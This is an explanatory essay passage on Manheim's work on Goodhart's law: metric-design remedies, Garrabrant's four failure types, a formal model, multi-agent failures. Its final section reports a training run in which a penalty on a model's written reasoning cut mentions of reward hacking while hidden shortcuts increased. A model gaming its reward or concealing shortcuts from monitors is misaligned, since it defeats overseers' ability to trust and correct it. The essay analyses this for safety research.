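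He also considers dividing a company into independent units, each with a simple goal. This works when the units have little to do with each other. A shop does not need to know how to make what it sells, and a distributor only has to deliver it safely and on time. But sales staff who earn commission may promise customers too much at too low a price, leaving the engineers to build something inferior. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist to avoid the cost of arranging every such dealing by contract, and a company that splits itself up has to pay that cost again.

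Manheim recommends using both a mission and metrics. Everyone should be able to see how their own goals serve the mission and how they gain from it, and the metrics should support those goals. He thinks a strong enough mission might align people without any metrics. The September essay does not test this, but Manheim later cites research by the economist Imran Rasul and colleagues, including a study of the Nigerian civil service, which found that giving officials more autonomy made them more effective. This supports relying less on measurement, though it does not show that a mission caused the improvement. The advice is also circular, because an organization with unclear goals may find it just as hard to state its mission. Manheim's only answer is to begin by clearing up the confusion.

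In the February 2017 essay on Ribbonfarm, Manheim accepts that nobody has a complete model of an organization and advises using several incomplete ones. He reviews a century of management theories, including Frederick Taylor's timed factory work, Max Weber's strict hierarchies and the later movement that put workers' fulfillment first. Each was partly right but failed when managers applied it rigidly. He compares the problem to controlling Zika, a virus that mosquitoes spread. A biologist would remove the plants where mosquitoes breed, a meteorologist would watch for dangerous temperatures, and an ecologist would bring in predators. None of their models is complete, but together they can keep the disease out of Florida. Manheim warns against letting every model rule out options, since a manager may then have none left. For cases where two models point to opposite actions, he offers little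 advice beyond noticing the disagreement and being less confident.

### Designing better metrics

Manheim turned these ideas into practical advice in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. In the November 2018 working paper, he cites the September essay for the claim that unclear goals lead people to measure whatever is convenient. He also thanks Demski and Scott Garrabrant, his co-author on AI, for prompting his interest in Goodhart's law, and Venkatesh Rao for letting him explore the ideas on Ribbonfarm. In the January 2020 revision, he instead cites a 2015 piece by Nate Soares for the claim about unclear goals, and adds a step-by-step design process. The journal *Patterns* published the final version in October 2023.

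The paper's main remedies, with the costs Manheim gives for each, are these:

| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence check | People agree on what they want before they choose a number | Long discussions, which small decisions do not justify |
| Pre-gaming | Designers imagine how they would game the metric, then close the gaps | Time, and extra rules that can take away useful discretion |
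| Diversification | Several measures cover more of the goal | Confusion about priorities, and more measures to protect from gaming |
| Secrecy | People cannot aim at a number they do not know | Less trust, and protection that fades as people work out the metric |
| Randomization | Gaming any one measure pays less on average | Rewards that seem unfair and follow the goal less closely |
| Post-hoc choice | Evaluators can drop a measure after seeing that people gamed it | Slow feedback, and room for favoritism |
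| Limits | People have less reason to push a number to extremes | Complacency once they reach the standard |
| Not measuring | There is no number to distort | That part of the system may go unmanaged |

In the 2018 version, Manheim says he intends the list of strategies to be exhaustive. By 2023 he calls the list of metric features partial and has added new sources of data to it. The benefits and drawbacks he describes are his own judgments, and he does not compare the remedies in an experiment.

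His example for diversification is a school whose rating depends 50 percent on reading and 50 percent on arithmetic, so science, art and physical education don't count. Suppose the school has 25 hours a week for the five subjects, and results in each subject rise with the square root of the hours spent on it. If the school cares only about its rating, it will spend 12.5 hours each on reading and arithmetic and none on the other three.

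Manheim suggests that even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as the time spent in art classes, helps. In this model, the best number of hours for a subject is proportional to the square of its weight, so a small weight gives art little time. If art counts for 10 percent and reading and arithmetic for 45 percent each, art gets only about 36 minutes a week. If art counts for 20 percent and the other two for 40 percent each, it gets about 2 hours and 47 minutes. Science and physical education still get no time in either case.

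The ministry could give all five subjects a weight of 20 percent, and the school would then spend five hours on each. But five tests take more time away from teaching, and pupils who cheat in arithmetic can cheat in science too. If the ministry counts hours of art, a school can fill them without teaching anything.

Randomization would avoid some of this. If the ministry tested one subject a year and chose it at random after teaching ended, each subject would still have an expected weight of 20 percent, and pupils would sit only one test. But a school strong in art and weak in science would do well or badly depending on the draw, and its teachers could fairly complain. If the ministry never repeated a subject until it had tested all five, schools would know the last one in advance.

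Post-hoc choice would let the ministry ignore the arithmetic scores if it found that teachers had drilled tricks for multiple-choice questions. Manheim would limit this power to dropping or reweighting measures from a list announced beforehand, and would prefer to give it to someone with no stake in the result. Pre-gaming might have revealed the tricks before the first test. The ministry should not respond by prescribing how teachers spend each hour, because they need discretion over their time to teach well.

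A limit could mean paying a bonus to every school that reaches a set standard, with nothing extra for going beyond it. Schools close to the standard would still have a reason to cheat. Limits can also backfire, and Manheim gives the example of airline crews. After regulators capped crews' working hours and airlines had to log them, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. He thinks the crews may now be more overworked than before.

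If none of this is good enough, Manheim would rather have no metric than a bad one. He also suggests keeping the measure but dropping the reward, so that scores serve only as feedback. It is hard to keep using scores only as feedback. For example, Britain introduced a phonics check to identify young children at risk of struggling with reading, and it soon became a way of judging teachers and schools.

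Cedric Chin, who writes about business on the site Commoncog, argues that Goodhart's law is of little use without methods for improving the system. Drawing on the statistician Donald Wheeler's work, he says that people under pressure to hit a number can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. His criticism applies to the June essay, where Manheim explains why metrics fail but offers almost no help. It applies less to the later paper, but most of the remedies there, including secrecy, randomization and choosing metrics after the fact, only make distortion less rewarding and do not help a teacher teach arithmetic better. Manheim is closest to Chin when he tells designers to work out what causes the result they want, and when he suggests using scores to find people who excel so they can mentor those falling behind.

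## From organizations to AI alignment

Manheim's work on AI and Goodhart's law grew out of a post by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their designers want. The designers usually have to express this as some score, and a powerful system may push the score much further than any employee would. In "Goodhart Taxonomy", from December 2017, Garrabrant proposed that proxies fail in at least four ways. He illustrates them in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) with height as a proxy for basketball ability:

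- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for whatever separates it from the goal. Height helps, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship may not hold. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.
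- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal, or the other way round. Practicing basketball does not make anyone taller.
- Adversarial: people with other goals exploit the proxy. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

Manheim commented on Garrabrant's post that he thought the adversarial type was the only one Goodhart might have intended, and linked to his June 2016 essay as a longer argument that the dynamics were more complex. He also suggested that they formalize the subject together after he finished his dissertation. Their paper appeared in March 2018, and Garrabrant announced that Manheim had "helped write up my taxonomy".

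### What the 2018 paper added

Manheim and Garrabrant start from a system that can be in any of a set of states $S$. The regulator's true goal gives each state $s$ a value $G(s)$. The regulator cannot act on $G$ directly, so it uses a metric $M(s)$, chooses a threshold $c$, and admits only the states that reach it:

$$A = \{\, s \in S : M(s) \ge c \,\}$$

A university that admits applicants with test scores above $c$ is doing this, with each applicant as a state. Raising $c$ means optimizing harder. A Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relationship between the goal and its proxy collapses under optimization.

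In the regressional case, the metric $M$ is the goal $G$ plus random noise. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A state with $M = 4$ has an expected $G$ of 2, because the goal and the noise contribute equally on average. If the regulator sets the threshold at 4, about one state in 430 passes, and those that pass average 4.4 on the metric and 2.2 on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect the most fundamental Goodhart effect because it occurs with any inexact metric.

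It may not be a Goodhart effect. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* contains the objection that if a seven-foot player is still better on average than a shorter one, height has not become a worse measure. In the numerical example, the correlation between metric and goal does fall, from 0.71 across all states to 0.27 among those above the threshold. But Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, so the regulator should still pick the state with the highest score, and can halve that score to get a realistic estimate of the goal.

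The paper splits the extremal type in two. One kind occurs when the regulator's model is too simple. Suppose a farmer tries small doses of fertilizer, up to 5 units, and concludes that each unit adds one unit of crops. The true gain from a dose of $x$ is

$$G = x - \frac{x^2}{100}$$

so within the range the farmer has tried, the estimate is off by at most 0.25. The best dose is 50, which adds 25 units of crops. At a dose of 100 the farmer expects 100 extra units and gets none. Machine learning systems make the same mistake when they fit a simple curve to data that cover too narrow a range.

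The other kind is a change of regime, where the regulator has learned the right relationship for ordinary conditions but a different one holds beyond them. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed its makers designed it for. Readings near the top of its range then correspond to more damage than the regulator would predict from earlier data.

Regressional and extremal effects can occur when a regulator merely chooses among existing states. Causal effects require it to change something. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills may find that the windmills slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases, which are easiest to see in a school:

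- The regulator changes a shared cause of the goal and the metric. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, two tests that both depend on those skills will probably track each other less closely.
- The regulator changes a step between the goal and the metric. Learning affects the answers on the page, which determine the score, so filling in a pupil's answers raises the score without any learning.
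- The regulator changes the metric itself, as when a teacher alters the grades.

They write that none of this requires an incorrect understanding of the relationships. Soon afterwards, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim called causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding". The paper's version is better, because a teacher who alters grades may fully understand what the grades used to mean.

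Adversarial effects involve an agent with goals of its own. In one case, which Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell's law, the agent takes advantage of a metric the regulator has already chosen:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

Suppose an employer wants skill, $G_R$, but hires on interview performance, $M_R$, which is skill plus polish, $X$. A recruiting agency wants high fees, $G_A$. It chooses which candidates to send by multiplying fee by polish, with both measured from the average. The product is high for polished candidates with high fees, and also for unpolished candidates with low fees. The employer then rejects most of the unpolished ones and ends up with the candidates who earn the agency the most. Across all candidates, the agency's formula has no correlation with its fees. (This is true only if polish averages zero, a condition the paper omits.)

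In the other adversarial case, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Altered grades are a causal effect if the teacher is the regulator, but a cobra effect if the teacher works for a school that pays for good grades.

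This shows a weakness in the scheme, because the first three types describe how a relationship breaks while the adversarial type describes who breaks it. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent can break it in any of the first three ways, through noise, extremes or causes. In reply to similar complaints in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim agreed that the adversarial type was less clear than the others and needed more work.

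### How much came from the essays

The essays already described causal and adversarial failures, although Manheim had not given them those names. In June 2016 he used Shalizi's graph to distinguish using a grade for prediction from changing the grade, and his example of grade inflation is a case of changing the metric itself. He also described teachers who coach pupils in multiple-choice tricks, which is a cobra effect because the teachers are responding to a reward that someone else set. The same is true of the employees in the September essay who learn how the company calculates bonuses.

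The essays describe the extremal type only in outline. A metric that leaves out most of a system is an insufficient model, and Manheim expected the gap between metric and goal to widen as people optimized. But he did not discuss how a metric could fit all existing observations and still fail outside their range. The essays attribute failures to metrics that omit something or to people who exploit them. They do not cover regressional failure, which random noise alone can cause. Manheim and Garrabrant credit Gregory Lewis's 2014 post "Why the tails come apart" for the idea of regressional failure.

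The paper also leaves out some of what was in the essays. Its model assumes a goal that gives every state a definite value, even if the regulator cannot observe that value. An organization that has not worked out what it wants has no such goal, so the main problem of the September essay cannot arise in the model. The model also has no counterpart for reification, which is a mistake people make about a number.

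None of the seven entries in the paper's reference list is an essay by Manheim, but a footnote repeats his June 2016 distinction between a measure and a metric. The paper's example of a teacher who alters grades also resembles his example of grade inflation. Manheim worked on both texts, so he may well have carried these details over, though teachers and grades are common examples in this subject.

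His comment under Garrabrant's post is stronger evidence, since it shows that he came to the collaboration with the June essay in mind. It is not evidence that the essay shaped the four types, because Garrabrant had already published them. Manheim also credits Garrabrant and Demski with prompting his interest in Goodhart's law.

Manheim cited the essays directly in November 2018, in a discussion under "Subsystem Alignment", a post by Demski and Garrabrant about keeping the parts of an AI system working toward the same goal. When the discussion turned to whether business research could help, Manheim replied that the literature was "not great for the purposes here", because principal-agent models assume that someone can turn the goal into a good metric, which alignment researchers cannot take for granted. He linked to his March 2016 essay to argue that nobody has good answers to the complexity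 of management, and to the September one on failures that come from underspecified goals, which he called "fundamentally impossible", presumably meaning impossible to prevent.

The other commenter had not expected business to have solved the problem, but thought its failures might be instructive. That seems right, and Manheim's work supports it, since the cobra effects in his paper with Garrabrant are principal-agent problems.

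### Why Manheim worried about causes

When Garrabrant wrote his post, he could not think of a good AI example of the causal type. He thought most AI systems did not work in settings where it would matter, and that the rest could easily avoid it. Manheim took the opposite view in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*. He thought careful designers could deal with regressional and extremal effects by limiting how hard a system optimizes, letting people revise the metric, and checking the results before the system moves into unfamiliar conditions.

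Caution helps less when an AI system is wrong about causes. If a government kills birds because they eat crops, it may lose more crops to the insects that the birds used to eat. An AI system told to keep its side effects small would not avoid this, because it would predict them with the same faulty model that led it to kill the birds.

Garrabrant had suggested using statistics to check that the proxy causes the goal. Manheim answered that even randomized trials cannot establish this well unless they test every combination of factors. Ten factors that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. That requirement is too strict, since most of the combinations matter only if the factors interact. Manheim also called inferring causes NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every large case. When a reader asked in what sense, he pointed to a paper and said that computational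 complexity was not his area.

Manheim's example of the birds does not depend on either claim. His emphasis on causes resembles the June essay more than Garrabrant's post, though he does not credit the essay for it. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi write in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that causality also remains a central question in later attempts to formalize the law.

### Several agents with separate goals

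The paper with Garrabrant, like the June and September essays, has someone in charge who chooses the metric. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which a journal published in 2019, considers several agents who each have their own goal and metric, with nobody coordinating them. He counts it as a failure when an agent damages its own results because of what other agents do. He lists five kinds:

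- Accidental steering: agents jointly push a system into a condition that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that they have less left for research.
- Adversarial optimization: one agent exploits the gaps in another's model, as when traders move a price to lure others into buying or selling.
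- Input spoofing and filtering: one agent gives another false evidence or hides true evidence, for instance by posting fake reviews.
- Goal co-option: one agent gains control of the computers another runs on, and changes its reward, data or output.

Manheim's example of accidental steering is overfishing across several regions. In his model each group $i$ sees only its own catch, $x_i$, and everyone's goal depends on the total:

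$$G = \begin{cases} a + \sum x_i & \text{if } \sum x_i \le T \\ a - \sum x_i & \text{if } \sum x_i > T \end{cases}$$

Suppose there are three fleets, $a$ is 20, and the fish population collapses if the total catch exceeds $T = 10$. If each fleet catches 3 units, the total is 9 and $G$ is 29. If one fleet raises its catch to 4, the total is 10 and $G$ rises to 30. If all three raise their catch to 4, each fleet's own metric goes up by a third, but the total is 12 and $G$ falls to 8.

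This is an extremal change of regime that several agents cause together. Manheim later described all the failures in the paper as single-agent failures that arise from misaligned goals or poor coordination, and admitted that he had cleared up less of the confusion than he had hoped. Goal co-option does not fit that description. It is a security failure that has little to do with proxies, because if an attacker rewrites a system's reward, the system will fail even if the original metric matched the goal exactly.

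Manheim argues that such failures are in some sense unavoidable, because no agent can fully model the others. In Texas Hold'em, for example, adding a third player multiplies the number of possible deals by about a thousand, even before anyone bets. Each player also has to infer the others' cards from bets that may be meant to deceive.

He then returns to Conant and Ashby's theorem, which he had used in the September essay, and takes it to mean that control will be imperfect if the system is more complex than the model. The theorem doesn't support this either, since it sets no minimum complexity for the model. Still, this is the clearest case of an argument from the essays reappearing in his work on AI, although he cites only the theorem and not the essay.

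Remedies designed for a single system also help less here. One is to choose at random among the highest-scoring actions instead of always taking the top one. Manheim thinks this can keep a system from accidentally exploiting others or optimizing too far, but it does not protect the system from agents who exploit it.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has since provided the kind of AI example that Garrabrant could not think of. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps people notice reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

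Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run, separate from any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

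If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end. The model did not mention about 11 of the original 100 and about 46 of the later 126, so the number it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. The vocabulary of hacking declined much faster than that, perhaps because the model discussed the shortcuts more briefly or in other words.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The rise in shortcuts may have had another cause.

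The case fits the causal type fairly well, because the metric itself changed. A shortcut appears in the reasoning only if the model takes it and writes about it. At the start, the model wrote about nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, so the reasoning was a good guide to its behavior. Training then made the model write about its shortcuts less often, but did not make them rarer. The relationship weakened but did not collapse, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

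You could also call it a cobra effect if you treat the model as an agent with its own goals that learned to avoid a penalty, but the figures do not show that it intended to hide anything. The causal label requires only that training changed the text. The timing is slightly at odds with Manheim's expectation that causal mistakes would show up when people deployed AI systems widely, not in limited tests beforehand.

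Google uses the run to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. In the June essay's terms, Google wants the reasoning to remain a measure for people to read and not become a metric that determines the model's reward.
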